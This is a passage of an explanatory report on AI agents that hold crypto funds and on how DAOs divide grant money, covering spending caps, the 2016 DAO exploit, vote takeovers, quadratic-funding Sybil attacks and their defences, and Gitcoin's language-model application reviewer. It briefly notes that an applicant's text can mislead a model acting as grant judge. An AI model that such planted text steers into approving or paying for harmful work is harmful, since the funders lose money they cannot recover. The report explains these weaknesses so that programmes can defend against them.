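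The formula assumes that one cap covers all the money. If an agent has ten wallets, each with a daily cap of 500 dollars, it can lose 5,000 dollars a day. The same problem can occur in a single wallet. Coinbase includes a random number in each spend permission to keep otherwise identical permissions distinct, so an owner who approves a 100-dollar permission twice has probably allowed 200 dollars. One of Coinbase's sample policies limits each transaction to 100 dollars but sets no limit on the total, so unless the owner adds another rule, 50 transactions can take 5,000 dollars. The remedy is to hold the money in one place and count every agent's spending toward a single cap.

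A cap also becomes weaker when it covers a token with an unstable price. At the two prices reported for the day of Lobstar Wilde's gift, a cap of 60,000 LOBSTAR would have been worth either 286 or 506 dollars. A cap in dollars needs a price source, and a small market is a poor one. In a pool that keeps the product of its two reserves constant, selling an amount of a token equal to about 41% of the pool's reserve of it halves the price. A 500-dollar cap that relies on that price would then allow twice as many tokens to leave. The thief wouldn't get the full quoted value when selling them, but the treasury would still lose them. It is safer to apply the cap only to stablecoins and require extra signatures to send anything else.

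### Which known losses a contract could have reduced

A $500 daily cap would have stopped the transfer from the Grok-linked wallet only if the cap counted DRB tokens. A limit like Circle's would have stopped neither that transfer nor Lobstar Wilde's gift. An allowlist would have stopped both, but it would also have prevented Lobstar Wilde from giving money to strangers.

For owockibot, the type of key mattered more than a cap would have. The bot published the wallet's own key, whereas a restricted key would have held an attacker to its limits. Even with a restricted key, a daily cap of $500 would not have guaranteed a smaller loss. The team disconnected the bot five days after the leak, so the formula gives a maximum loss of $3,000, more than the $2,100 that went missing. A daily cap of $100 would have limited the loss to $600 and still covered one average task a day.

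At aixbt, a spending cap would have helped only if nobody could raise it from the operators' dashboard. At Step Finance, the compromised devices belonged to executives, so limits on an agent wouldn't have mattered, but a delay on large withdrawals might have given someone time to cancel them. Limits on weaker keys wouldn't have protected the fourteen Bankr wallets if the attacker had the original keys.

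In these losses, contract limits would have worked best where an agent made one huge payment by mistake or on a stranger's orders. They work less well against someone who has stolen the owner's authority. The losses don't show what a limit can do about a normal-sized payment made for a bad purpose.

### Turning a purpose rule into a condition

A grant of 800 dollars for the trawler module would meet every condition in the contract above but would break the hypothetical DAO's rule against harming living things. The contract can't check what the developer plans to write or what the developer does with the money. People can follow the tokens on the ledger, but usually only until the developer exchanges them for ordinary money.

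Marino and Juels note that contracts can receive information about the outside world through services called oracles. A contract can check that a report came from the right oracle, but not whether the report is true. To enforce a purpose rule, the DAO therefore has to replace the purpose with data the contract can compare, and somebody has to supply that data.

The simplest substitute is an allowlist of vetted projects, which moves the DAO's trust from the agent to the committee that vetted them. Because one decision covers many payments, the list takes little work to run, but it also lets the trawler module through.

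An attestation can be more specific. Here the word means a signed statement about a grant, not the hardware certificates described earlier. The contract could require a recognised reviewer to have signed a statement within the past 30 days that this application meets the charter. A careful reviewer would catch the trawler module. But the DAO now depends on the reviewer's honesty and competence, and on the developer describing the work truthfully. Anyone who obtains the reviewer's key can also certify whatever they like.

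The DAO could also use an outside judge, such as a jury or an arbitrator, with the contract holding the money until the judge has ruled or the time for objections has passed. A judge can hear both sides and consider unforeseen cases, such as a module that conservationists and trawler crews could both use. This is slow and expensive for an 800-dollar grant, so a DAO would probably use it only when somebody objects, which requires somebody to read the applications. The judge could be a language model, but the developer's text can mislead that model just as it can mislead the agent.

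Paying in stages limits the damage when any of these methods fails. The contract might release 200 dollars at the start and the rest after a reviewer has seen the code. The developer can still misuse the first 200 dollars or change the module after the last payment.

Each method still helps the DAO, because members only have to trust a named committee, reviewer or judge, whose decisions they can check and whom they can replace. The contract ensures that nobody gets paid without that party's approval, but it can't verify the ethical judgement, human or machine, behind the approval.

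### Treasuries without judgement

Revnets, the ownerless treasuries mentioned earlier, avoid the problem because no person or model decides on payments, so there is nobody to persuade. According to Owocki, not even their designers can change a setting after launch. Typically, people pay in and receive tokens at a price that follows a preset schedule, and can later return the tokens for a share of the treasury.

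A revnet's fixed rules protect against bad decisions after launch, but not against bad rules. Its designers have to decide in advance how the money will flow, and they can't correct a poor choice later. If they left out a rule against harmful projects, nobody can add one, and an allowlist fixed at launch would soon be out of date. Owocki places AutoPGF in between. It distributes money automatically according to signals such as fees and usage, but a governance process can adjust the settings. This lets the people who control the process correct mistakes, but they can also introduce new ones. Voters have sometimes used such power to take over a treasury.

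If nobody can change a treasury's code, the code must do what its designers intended. The DAO of 2016 is the standard example of code that didn't. Its members voted on proposals, and volunteer curators kept an allowlist of addresses that proposals could pay. Dissatisfied members could leave and move their share of the ether into a new fund.

In June 2016 an attacker moved about 3.6 million ether, roughly a third of the total, out of The DAO. The curators' allowlist didn't help because the flaw was in the code that let members leave with their share of the funds. The contract sent a member's money before updating its record of what that member was owed, so the attacker could claim the same share repeatedly. A contract that enforces a daily cap must likewise add each payment to the day's total before sending the money. Otherwise, a recipient may be able to trigger another payment while the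 total still shows the old figure.

The DAO's written rules were reasonable, and each member was supposed to get one share. But its terms said that the code took precedence over any explanation of it, and someone claiming to be the attacker argued that this made taking the money legitimate. Coinbase's spend permissions carry a similar risk on a smaller scale, because the contract that enforces them becomes an owner of the user's wallet and is restrained only by its own code. Coinbase lists two private audits of that contract and a public competition to find flaws in it, all in late 2024. Such reviews make a serious mistake less likely but can't rule one out.

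The DAO's code also happened to contain a delay that prevented the attacker from withdrawing the ether for about four weeks, while the Ethereum community argued about what to do. In July 2016 most of the community adopted a change to the ledger that returned the money to the members. A minority refused on principle and continued using the old ledger, now called Ethereum Classic, where the attacker kept the coins.

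## How DAOs divide grant money, and how votes and matching were gamed

Some of The DAO's members never claimed their share of the ether that the 2016 ledger change returned. In January 2026 a new body, TheDAO Security Fund, announced that it would put more than 75,000 unclaimed ether, worth over $220 million, towards Ethereum's security. Gitcoin's *TheDAO Security Fund* (2026) explains that the fund will stake most of the ether (lock it up to help run the network in return for income) and give away the income, an estimated $8 million a year. It plans to divide the money by quadratic funding, retroactive grants and ranked-choice voting. People make the decisions under all of these methods, as they do in token votes and committees, and models that set grants are meant to improve on those human decisions.

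### Token votes and committees

In the summer of 2026, holders of Gitcoin's GTC token approved a budget of $1,182,814 for the second half of the year. They voted on Snapshot, a service that counts votes off the blockchain, so signers still had to move the money between two shared wallets (Gitcoin, 2026).

Zcash, a cryptocurrency designed for private payments, awards grants through both votes and a committee. In September 2026 its coin holders voted on grants for finished work. After a month of review, they had twelve days to vote on 37 proposals (*Q3 Coinholder-Directed Retroactive Grants Program Voting Now Open!*, 2026), which is a lot of reading for someone with a small holding. The committee has five members. In the minutes of the committee's 31 August meeting, Zcash Community Grants (2026) named the members who opposed two of the grants and noted that another, Paul, recused himself from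 one discussion.

### Takeovers by vote

A token vote protects a treasury only if the people who want to protect it hold enough tokens and vote. Beanstalk, which issued a stablecoin, lost its funds to a vote in April 2022. Its rules let a two-thirds majority carry out a proposal immediately if it had been public for a day. An attacker submitted a proposal that paid Beanstalk's funds to the attacker, waited a day, and borrowed about $1 billion through a flash loan, which the borrower must repay within the same transaction. In that one transaction, the attacker deposited the borrowed money in Beanstalk to get the necessary votes, passed the proposal, collected the funds and repaid the loan. Press reports put the loss at about $182 million, of which the attacker kept less than half.

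Build Finance, a much smaller DAO, lost about $470,000 by press estimates in February 2022. Its members could vote to transfer control of the contract that issued its tokens. Someone with a large holding proposed to take control, and too few other members voted against it. That person then issued new tokens and used them to drain the DAO's funds.

The third case was less clearly a takeover. In July 2024 a group led by a trader known as Humpy proposed that Compound, a lending service, put 499,000 of its COMP tokens, worth about $24 million, into an investment product the group had designed. The proposal passed by 682,191 votes to 633,636. Opponents called it an attack on the treasury, while supporters could point out that they had bought their tokens and won the vote. Compound's contract delays the execution of approved proposals, and the two sides used the delay to negotiate. Humpy's group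 dropped the proposal in return for a plan to share some of Compound's income with token holders.

Each of the three proposals satisfied its DAO's authorisation rule. Beanstalk could have prevented its loss by counting only votes that people already held when the proposal appeared. This restriction would not have helped Build Finance or Compound, whose challengers had acquired their tokens in the ordinary way.

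### The quadratic formula

Votes can also go wrong when everyone is honest, because a majority vote measures how many people want something but not how much they want it. Suppose a software library costs $5,000, ten of a DAO's hundred members would each gain $1,000 from it, and the rest would never use it. The library is worth twice its cost, but the majority would reject it and none of the ten would pay for it alone.

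Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, proposed quadratic funding to deal with this. People donate to the projects they value, and a sponsor tops up the donations. If a project's donors give c₁, c₂ and so on up to cₙ, its total is

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

and the match is F minus the donations themselves. One donor who gives $100 produces a total of (√100)² = $100, so the match is zero. If 100 accounts give $1 each, the total is (100 × √1)² = $10,000 and the match is $9,900.

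The square roots are meant to correct free-riding. With ordinary donations, a selfish donor stops giving when another dollar for the project is worth less than a dollar to them, and ignores its value to everyone else. Under the formula, a donor's extra dollar raises the project's total by S/√cᵢ dollars, where S is the sum of all the square roots and cᵢ is what the donor has given so far. The donor therefore keeps giving until another dollar of funding is worth only √cᵢ/S dollars to them. These fractions add up to 1 across all donors, so donors stop when another dollar of funding is worth exactly one dollar to the group, and any further funding would cost more than it was worth.

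This proof assumes that people act independently and that the sponsor can pay the whole match, from taxes if necessary. Grant programmes can't levy taxes. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) points out that the ideal match will usually exceed the money available, so programmes scale every match down to fit the pool. *Optimal Allocation of Limited Funds in Quadratic Funding* (2022) argues that a version of the formula still divides a limited pool in the best way. In that version, the programme keeps the donations and pays out only the pool, whereas Gitcoin's rounds pass the donations on to the projects.

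### One donor with a hundred accounts

Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl also assume that the sponsor can tell citizens apart. On a blockchain, anybody can open another account in seconds. In a Sybil attack, one person poses as many to gain votes or matching funds, and the quadratic formula makes this very profitable. Someone who splits D dollars equally among k accounts earns an ideal match of D × (k − 1), so the reward grows with every account.

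Suppose the invented DAO has a matching pool of $1,110 and three projects that have each raised $100. The mapping library's only donor is its own developer.

| Project | Donations | Ideal match | Share of the pool | Share after the developer uses 100 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping library | 1 × $100 | $0 | $0 | $495 |
| Font project | 100 × $1 | $9,900 | $893 | $495 |
| Password tool | 25 × $4 | $2,400 | $217 | $120 |

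The developer gets the $100 back as a donation and gains $495, all at the expense of the other two projects. The attack needs 99 extra accounts, so it is profitable as long as each costs less than $5 to set up.

Collusion achieves the same result with real people. The developer could give a hundred friends a dollar each to donate, and all of them would pass an identity check. This can be hard to tell apart from ordinary campaigning. Gitcoin correctly advises projects that 50 supporters giving $2 each will attract far more matching than one giving $100 (the ideal match is $4,900). The donation totals would look the same if the project secretly refunded those 50 supporters.

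### How well the defences worked

Most programmes start with an identity score. Gitcoin Passport, now called Human Passport, estimates how likely an account is to belong to a distinct person, partly from "stamps" that people collect by linking other accounts or credentials. Giveth, a donation platform, ran two quadratic rounds for Gitcoin in October 2025. It matched only donations above $1 from people with a model score over 50 or a stamp score over 15. Even an imperfect score helps, because it also makes fake accounts more expensive. The $1 minimum helps too, because someone with $100 can spread it across only about 100 accounts.

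Giveth (2025) acknowledges that some fake donors still got through. The second defence is to change the formula. A project's match is the sum of 2√(cᵢcⱼ) over every pair of donors who gave cᵢ and cⱼ. With $1 each, 100 donors form 4,950 pairs worth $2 each, which gives the $9,900 again. Pairwise-bounded matching pays less for pairs who keep supporting the same projects. *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding* (dwddao, sejalrekhan97 and colleagues) credits it with a "dominance reduction" of 20–30% but doesn't explain the measure.

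Connection-Oriented Cluster Matching (COCM) gives less weight to support from groups of donors who seem closely connected. In the extreme case, counting the developer's 100 accounts as one donor would cut the ideal match from $9,900 to nothing. Giveth first blended COCM with the ordinary formula, then used it alone in a climate round. *GIV-Earth Round Results & Wrap-up* (2024), which describes that round, claims that COCM significantly dampens Sybil attacks and collusion.

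The best evidence for that claim comes from the October 2025 rounds. Giveth's staff looked by hand for fake donors who had passed the identity check, and found that excluding them made no practical difference once COCM had set the amounts. This is encouraging, but Giveth was testing its own rounds, and the test covers only the fakes its staff spotted. It also doesn't measure how much COCM reduced matching funds for honest groups. Members of a local club may give to the same few projects because they care about the same things, and dwddao and colleagues ask whether a funding formula should penalize that.

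Caps on each project's match also limit what an attacker can win, but they make the match a less accurate measure of donor support. In Giveth's larger round, which had a pool of $200,000, ten projects hit the $10,000 cap and took half the money. Human Passport had 604 donors, perhaps because many donors had to use it anyway, while DeVouch received the same match with about 29. Among projects at the cap, a higher match per donor only means fewer donors, although Giveth treats a high figure as a sign of a diverse donor community.

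A much bigger round followed in April and May 2026, when TheDAO Security Fund and Giveth distributed 637.4 ETH among 134 security projects. EtherWorld's *Ethereum Security QF Round Closes With Record 637 ETH Matching Pool* (2026) reports 3,934 donors and more than $315,000 in donations. The organisers combined COCM with identity scores, a 5% cap and a minimum payment for every accepted project. They excluded suspected Sybil clusters from the matching, and Giveth's *Matching Eligibility for Donations* also excluded money that had already passed through a project. Security experts with a special badge had four times the normal weight in the calculation, and 172 of the 200 badge holders took part.

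EtherWorld, Giveth's media partner, calls the allocation credible but doesn't test how much cheating got through. It does point out that several of the top ten projects carried the name of the same security group, SEAL. The cap applied to each project separately. SEAL's projects do different things and may well deserve the money, but a less scrupulous group could get around the cap by presenting one project as four. Giveth has since published a dashboard, described in *A Month Focused on Ethereum Security*, that lets anyone try other settings on the round's data.

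Encrypted voting deals with bribery, which identity checks can't detect. In MACI (Minimum Anti-Collusion Infrastructure), voters submit encrypted votes and get no receipt proving how they voted. A briber can't tell whether the voter kept the bargain, so the bribe becomes a poor investment. Gitcoin used MACI for a 2025 round on privacy software that accepted 93 projects and counted 7,427 votes. Nobody has shown how many bribes it prevented, and secret bribes would be hard to count. According to dwddao and colleagues, MACI is still too awkward to use beyond mid-sized votes. It also does nothing about fake accounts, since their encrypted votes count like any others.

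### Paying for work after the fact

Retroactive funding rewards projects for what they have already done. Optimism, a network built on top of Ethereum, adopted it on the principle that "it's easier to agree on what was useful than what will be useful". Its first four rounds gave away more than 71 million of its OP tokens. Token holders vote on technical decisions, but a separate Citizens' House handles the grants. Each member of the House has one vote, so buying OP doesn't give anyone more influence over grants.

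Judging past work was also hard. According to dwddao and colleagues, the 24 judges in the first round struggled to tell how much more valuable one project was than another. By the third round, the judges had too much to read. In the fourth, they voted on metrics instead of individual projects, which saved effort but introduced selection bias.

How a programme combines judges' votes also involves a trade-off. Suppose five judges would give a project 10,000, 10,000, 12,000, 12,000 and 100,000 OP, and the last judge is a friend of the developer. The mean is 28,800, so the friend has more than doubled the grant. The median is 12,000, and it would stay there even if the friend had voted for a million OP. But the fifth judge's high vote would have just as little effect on the median if that judge were the only one who understood the project. Under median voting at Optimism, the top 1% of projects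 received only about six times as much as the median project, which is a narrow range if a few projects produce most of the benefit.

Retroactive funding also can't penalize harmful projects. They get nothing, the same as projects that had no effect, so a developer might gamble on risky work. One proposed remedy is an allocation bond, in which early funders put up money that they lose if later judges find their choices achieved little.

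Octant, another Ethereum programme, funds projects from staking income without spending its capital. People who lock up its GLM token receive a share of the income, which they can keep or direct to projects. Octant has also combined this model with quadratic funding. In a 2025 round with ENS, which runs a naming service for Ethereum accounts, a team from the two organisations chose which projects donors could support, according to Giveth's *ENS x Octant Public Goods Round Results & Wrap-up* (2025). Octant is also testing whether continuous funding works better than one-off grants.

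### Gitcoin changes course

Ethereum's programmes have distributed more than $150 million, according to dwddao and colleagues. Gitcoin Grants accounts for over $60 million, according to Gitcoin's June 2026 update. Its first quadratic round, in 2019, gave out $38,000, and its fifteenth gave out $4.4 million.

Despite this growth, in April 2025 Gitcoin closed Grants Lab, the unit that built its grant software, because it saw no clear path to profitability, as Squiffs (2025) reports in *Gitcoin to Shut Down Grants Lab*. The next round, GG24, offered about $1.8 million through six mechanisms, including $350,000 through Deep Funding. Outside partners supplied about 35% of the total. Gitcoin's figure of 54% seems to be the partners' money as a percentage of Gitcoin's own contribution. Donations in the quadratic rounds fell to $36,657 from $95,278 in the previous round, but there were only a third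 as many projects, so the average project raised slightly more. Gitcoin concluded that quadratic funding alone was "insufficient for reaching deeper, less visible layers" of infrastructure. Donors give to projects they have heard of, and these rarely include the code that popular tools rely on.

In early 2026, *Gitcoin d/acc 2026 Funding Initiative* (Mathilda DV.eth, 2026) proposed replacing Gitcoin Grants with a series of small campaigns for d/acc, or defensive accelerationism, the idea of speeding up technologies that protect people. Gitcoin would select the applicants, pay them as they reached milestones, and look for partners to contribute at least as much as it did. One reader calculated that the draft budgeted about $150,000 for matching and more than $1 million for running Gitcoin that year. The first-quarter budget report (MathildaDV, 2026) confirmed that the old programme was closing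 and the d/acc initiative would replace it.

Gitcoin's plan changed again within months. In the second-quarter report, MathildaDV (2026) doesn't mention d/acc and describes an app that steers people towards local shops, events and volunteering. Gitcoin says it will keep using quadratic funding, and in July it planned a round for October 2026. Its matching pool, which held $10.2 million in July, is still reserved for public goods, but Gitcoin now plans to spend it on jobs, mutual aid and physical spaces instead of open-source software for Ethereum.

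## Rules about what grants may fund

Grant programmes use eligibility rules to decide which projects may take part, before quadratic funding or retroactive voting determines how much each project gets. A purpose rule would naturally belong among these eligibility rules, but most of those that Ethereum's programmes publish cover other things, such as whether the code is open source or has been worked on recently.

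### What the programmes forbid

The fullest list of rules comes from GG22, Gitcoin's autumn 2024 round, which set both ethical standards and tests of activity. Optimism's fourth retroactive round that year relied more on facts a computer could look up, according to Optimism's *Retro Funding 4* (2024). For GG24, in 2025, Gitcoin summarises a shorter set of baseline rules that also covered the rounds Giveth ran for it.

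| Round | Ethical bans | Legal bans | Administrative tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gitcoin GG22 | Hate speech, fraud, content that could harm users, rewards for donating, faked donations | Breaking any applicable law | Open-source licence, signs of recent activity, one round per project |
| Gitcoin GG24, including the rounds on Giveth | None in Gitcoin's summary | None in Gitcoin's summary | Open source, active development, a verifiable team, a fit with the round's theme |
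| Optimism round 4 | Left to separate application rules | Living in a sanctioned country, failing to comply with identity checks | Public code, a contract in use before April 2024 and active on more than ten days |

Giveth may also apply its own rules to projects on its platform. Octant's 2025 round with ENS is harder to classify this way, because a team from the two organisations chose the projects and relied a good deal on its own judgement.

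GG22's ban on harm comes closest to the hypothetical DAO's rule against harming living things, but it is much narrower. It appears under the heading "Deceiving Users" and covers content that "could harm users or lead to unintended consequences". Fish aren't users, so the trawler module would probably pass if the fishing was legal. Read literally, though, the second half of the clause would exclude almost any program, since most software has unintended consequences. An older version, in Gitcoin's *Platform Level User Participation Policy*, covered only "malicious" content, which made more sense. Reviewers can't have applied the newer wording literally, so they must have relied on their own interpretation.

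The administrative tests are more precise and easier to pass with little work. A GG22 project needed three of four signs of activity: a first commit (a saved change to the code) more than 90 days old, a commit in the past 30 days, activity on more than 20 of the past 90 days, and more than one contributor. One forum user pointed out that an abandoned hackathon project could pass if someone edited its readme file, the page that introduces the code. Such a project already has an old first commit and usually several contributors, and the edit supplies the recent commit. The limit of one round per project was also flexible. When someone from Unlock asked whether Unlock Labs and Unlock DAO could enter different rounds, an organiser said they could because they were two entities.

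According to Gitcoin, a working group in its DAO both set and enforced the general eligibility policy, which the DAO's stewards ratified. Partners who ran their own "community rounds" had to supply reviewers. *GG20 Eligibility Criteria*, a vote posted by deltajuliet.eth, bound those partners to core rules against fraud, hate speech and rewards for donating, and against anything else "out of alignment with Gitcoin's essential intents". A reviewer could read that last phrase as covering the trawler module.

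### An application that a model reviewed

Deep Funding, which uses competing models to predict how jurors would value open-source projects, applied for a grant from Gitcoin on 31 March 2025. Within 49 minutes, a language model had reviewed the application and found that the project met all three criteria. Gitcoin approved it.

Gitcoin announced Checker, the software that ran the review, as a way to review applications at scale, more consistently and openly than people had managed. According to Gitcoin's code repository, the managers of a round write the criteria, and ChatGPT scores each project against them. Deep Funding's average score was 100%, based on a single evaluation, according to Gitcoin's *Deep Funding*. The published review has comments from the model and none from a person, so the score was apparently the model's alone.

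Two of the three criteria concerned Ethereum's infrastructure and pioneering development. The third was whether the project met Gitcoin's general eligibility criteria, "including open-source principles and ethical standards". The phrase "ethical standards" was therefore the only part of the three criteria that covered the ethical bans in the table. Gitcoin's *Deep Funding* (2025) records the model's answer that there was "no indication of ethical concerns". The answer cited GitHub activity as evidence of open-source principles but cited nothing about ethics.

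It is doubtful that the model was ever given the ethical rules. In January 2024, reviewing a proposed dashboard, it wrote that it could not judge compliance with the general policy without more information about that policy (Gitcoin's *Grant Review Dashboard* (2023) keeps the application's original date). It gave the same answer about a mentoring project in a review published by Gitcoin (2023), and in Gitcoin's *GrantsScope developed by Rohit Malekar* (2023) it noted that the full criteria were in a linked document it could not open. After the criteria for GG22 added wording about open-source principles and ethical standards, the model did give an answer. In October 2024 it wrote that GrantsScope, a tool that helps donors find projects, met ethical standards by "enhancing transparency and fairness in public goods funding". This praises the project's aims but does not address whether the applicant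 had lied or bribed donors.

Gitcoin may have supplied the full policy by then, or changed to a more confident model. But a reviewer that has only the phrase "ethical standards" and the applicant's own description will rarely find a violation, because few applicants describe one. The model could be more careful when a criterion depended on information the application was unlikely to contain. For example, one set of criteria required that a project's founders had never been involved in malicious activities, and its output was that there was too little information to tell, according to Gitcoin (2024).

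People could overrule the model, and in GG22 they at least sometimes assessed applications separately. Gitcoin says that the round combined Checker with manual evaluation. Gitcoin's *GrantsScope* (2024) shows that the model's review of GrantsScope arrived after three minutes and a human one after nearly three days. The person commented on user-centred design and the use of AI, but not on ethics. In some older cases the model can hardly have affected the outcome. One application offered feedback on Gitcoin's own grants process, and the model reviewed it almost five months after it was submitted. The model found that the application failed to explain how the work supported the community, yet Gitcoin (2023) lists it as approved.

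Decisions are hard to interpret when the only recorded reasons came from the model. Plebbit, a social media project, applied on 23 October 2024. Within three minutes, the model had generated an objection that the project made no significant direct contribution to Ethereum's infrastructure. Gitcoin's *Plebbit* (2024) lists the application as rejected. A person may have studied the application and agreed, or may have rejected it because of the model's comment.

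### Exclusions and appeals

Most exclusions that programmes have documented concern scope or paperwork. In its ninth round, Gitcoin disabled a grant for ARTSTRO, an art project on a rival blockchain, under a rule against projects unrelated to Ethereum (Gitcoin's *Ethereum Ecosystem Participation Policy (GR11, GR10, GR9, etc.)*). In GG22 a human reviewer turned down AuditDB, a marketplace for people who check smart contracts, because it wasn't infrastructure, though the reviewer accepted that it was open source and active, according to Gitcoin's *AuditDB* (2024). Giveth also failed to get into the infrastructure round, according to Gitcoin's *Giveth* (2024). A year later, Gitcoin moved its quadratic rounds to Giveth's platform.

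Optimism's *Retro Funding 6* reports that reviewers rejected 68 of 147 applications (46%) in the first phase. In Optimism's third round, 40 badgeholders (the people who vote on its grants) reviewed applications that had been reported and decided whether they broke the rules. Optimism's *RetroPGF 3* adds that another group of badgeholders heard appeals. Applicants could request another review but couldn't edit their applications, which at least kept them from describing a dubious project differently after learning what was wrong with it.

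Gitcoin has changed how it handles appeals since an early form that accepted four grounds: the reviewer had made a mistake, the policy had since changed, the policy was unclear, or the policy no longer fitted what the community wanted. If an appeal showed that a rule needed revising, it went to the public forum for debate. BrightID, a service for proving that an account belongs to one person, used this route to challenge a rule against projects with their own token. One participant in *Novel Situation #1* proposed an exception for tokens used only for governance, but acknowledged that projects would then describe every token as governance-only.

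Gitcoin's *Appeal Process*, later guidance for the people who run rounds, treats an appeal as a chance for the applicant to supply more details and says "It is not about a wrong decision". An operator who finds the details persuasive can approve the rejected project. This is quicker, but an applicant who objects to the rule itself has no obvious place to complain. Gitcoin's older *introduction to appeals for denied grants* was more open about error, acknowledging that reviewers sometimes excluded honest projects and let in fraudulent ones.

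In 2023 Gitcoin set aside $50,000 for projects with diverse teams. Critics objected that some reviewers belonged to projects competing for the money, DL News reported in *Gitcoin faces accusations ‘power was abused’ over diversity grant process*.

Gitcoin's *Zuzalu Continuous Innovation Eligibility* set a different sort of purpose rule for the rounds for Zuzalu, a pop-up community that began in Montenegro in 2023. Projects had to support Zuzalu's mission of building and funding communities in new ways. The manager of the first round recalls, in *Retrospective of the Zuzalu Gitcoin Rounds and Suggestions*, that the criteria were very broad. The organisers chose projects over a couple of calls, looking at applicants' websites and Twitter accounts and at whether they knew the applicants. The manager also describes a controversy over what the organisers let into a later round for events. Donors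 could support a two-hundred-person village that lasted eight weeks, or a small retreat for several friends who lived together. The suggested remedy was a set of numerical requirements, including a minimum of two weeks and between 50 and 300 residents. These would have excluded the retreat, but a large event with no clear purpose could still meet them.

### Shell's money

All of these rules apply to grant recipients, but in August 2023 Gitcoin's supporters found that they had no agreed rule about donors. The oil company Shell was to donate to Gitcoin's climate rounds for four quarters and contribute to a hackathon. The amount was not public, and Gitcoin's GTC token fell 8% on the news, according to The Defiant's *Gitcoin’s Collaboration With Shell Angers Crypto Community*.

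Defending Gitcoin in *A comment on the Shell X Gitcoin Partnership*, kyle argued that Gitcoin was right to take Shell's money on its own terms, but that presenting Shell as a partner without first asking the community may have been wrong. Gitcoin wanted to stay neutral and let each grantee decide whether to opt in to Shell's funding. GainForest, an environmental group, refused the money, citing Shell's record on climate and human rights. It argued that accepting a donation of any size gave the company legitimacy that would hurt climate projects in the long run.

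The opt-in let people with different ethics share one programme, but it worked imperfectly. One person filling in the form for a friend ticked every box and noticed only afterwards that this had included Shell. A youth climate group from Lebanon had raised $15 in donations and wondered whether so little matching money was worth letting Shell take the credit. One contributor, a veteran of the non-profit sector, said that foundations had always passed on money from sources people would consider dirty, and that the intermediary's good name made it acceptable. Another contributor wanted a short code of ethics listing the kinds of organisation that Gitcoin would not deal with.

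### Ways round a purpose rule

An applicant can describe the work misleadingly even when a programme has a clear rule against funding harm and its reviewers take the rule seriously. GG22 required projects to represent their intentions accurately, but a reviewer who reads only the application has little to compare it with. The applicant could describe the trawler module as a tool for "mapping marine biodiversity", which would be true of part of the code.

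An honest applicant can also change plans after being paid, and Gitcoin's checks come before payment. Gitcoin explains that in its 23rd round, it planned to wait until donations had closed, manually remove projects that broke its core rules, and then publish the results for a week of comments before paying. This process can catch projects that already have problems, but not those that change after payment. Paying in stages helps with projects that change early.

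A recipient can get around these rules in a third way, without lying or changing plans, because a grant for one thing frees the recipient's own money for another. Suppose the mapping library's developer has $2,000 to spend on software this year. Without a grant, the developer would spend $800 on maintaining the library and $1,200 on the trawler module. The DAO then grants $800 for the library alone.

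| | Spent on the library | Spent on the trawler module |
|---|---|---|
| Without the grant | $800 | $1,200 |
| With the grant | $800 | $2,000 |

The developer can produce receipts showing that every dollar of the grant was spent on the library, but the grant left the library's funding unchanged and increased the trawler module's by $800. The developer has kept the DAO's rule if it governs what the grant dollars pay for, but has broken it completely if it governs what they bring about.

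If the grant is g and the developer would have spent x of their own money on the library anyway, the grant frees the smaller of g and x for other uses. If the developer had planned to spend only $300 on the library, the $800 grant would have freed $300 for the trawler module and added $500 to the library. If they had planned to spend nothing, it would have freed nothing. The DAO can require the developer to keep spending $800 of their own on the library as well, but it has to take the developer's word for what the original plan was. It could also refuse to fund anyone who works on such modules, which would keep grants from freeing money for them but would exclude some useful libraries.

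The same arithmetic applies to attempts to avoid a sponsor's money. If a matching pool holds $100,000 from Shell and $200,000 from others, and the projects that refuse Shell's money are due $60,000, the organisers can pay them from the $200,000 and use Shell's money for the other projects. Every project then gets the same amount as if none had refused. Refusing still matters to a group that doesn't want its name associated with Shell's, which was a large part of GainForest's objection.

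Finally, other people may use the funded work to do harm. GG22 required open-source projects to let anyone copy, modify and redistribute their code, which makes the software a public good but also removes the developer's control over its use. A fishing company could take the mapping library and add the trawler module itself. The developer could try to prevent this with a licence that forbids harmful uses, but such a licence would probably count as non-permissive, which GG22 sent to manual review. A programme can judge the likely uses before it pays, but often nobody knows how a general-purpose library will be used.

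### An agent with a ban on funding harm

None of the agents described so far is known to have had instructions or code that forbade it to fund harm to living things. The ethical constraints on Truth Terminal's money, for instance, applied to people, not to the bot. An agent with such a ban may still exist, since an operator can put one in a private system prompt. Developers also train many commercial models to refuse some harmful requests, which might stop a few payments even if the wallet's owner wrote no rule. But none of these cases shows whether such a ban works.

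Gitcoin's Checker is the nearest real example of a model applying an ethical rule to money, though it only gave advice. It also shows that a rule like "Do not fund harm to life" would need more guidance, because the rule doesn't settle whether medical research on mice, software for farms that raise animals, or a data centre's use of water counts as harm. With a broad reading, the model will refuse many good grants, and with a narrow one it will approve anything an applicant describes politely. The DAO would have to decide some of these cases in advance, give the model those decisions as examples, and have it send the rest to a person. The agent should hold the money when it is unsure, because an applicant can appeal against a refusal but nobody can reverse a payment.

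### Broad bans or neutrality

The best argument for a broad ban is the leak described above. If money moves freely inside an organisation, a rule about individual projects constrains very little, and the only effective choice is whom to deal with. A ban on certain kinds of organisation is also easier to apply than a ban on certain effects, because reviewers can usually find out what an oil company does. GainForest's point about legitimacy also supports a broad ban, since a respected programme improves the reputation of its sponsors and grantees, in addition to any money that changes hands.

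Those who prefer neutrality reply that members of a large programme disagree about what is harmful and that, as kyle put it, "many ideals can co exist" in it. Broad bans also give power to whoever interprets them, which is worrying when some reviewers compete for the same funds. Bans cost money too, and contributors to the Shell thread pointed out how hard it had become to fill matching pools. One quoted commenter asked whether the views of people outside the climate round should count as much as those of a grantee in a poor country who needs the next dollar.

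Gitcoin was never strictly neutral, though. It excluded hate speech, closed-source software and, for a time, anything unrelated to Ethereum, and public goods programmes exist to favour some purposes over others. The practical disagreement is therefore over which bans to have. Specific bans seem to work better. With a rule against paying donors, applicants can tell whether it applies to them, reviewers can give a reason that someone else can check, and applicants can dispute that reason on appeal. A rule against "unintended consequences" is too vague to allow any of this. But specific bans miss cases their writers didn't foresee, and Gitcoin already had many such bans when Shell offered it money.

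## A language model as grant reviewer

Even after applying its eligibility rules, a programme usually has more acceptable projects than it can fund. One way to divide the money is to have a single language model read the applications and either score them or set the amounts itself. Thorne, James and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* that applicants now use AI to write proposals faster than people can review them, and this volume is a large part of the appeal of using a model.

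### A second opinion on human scores

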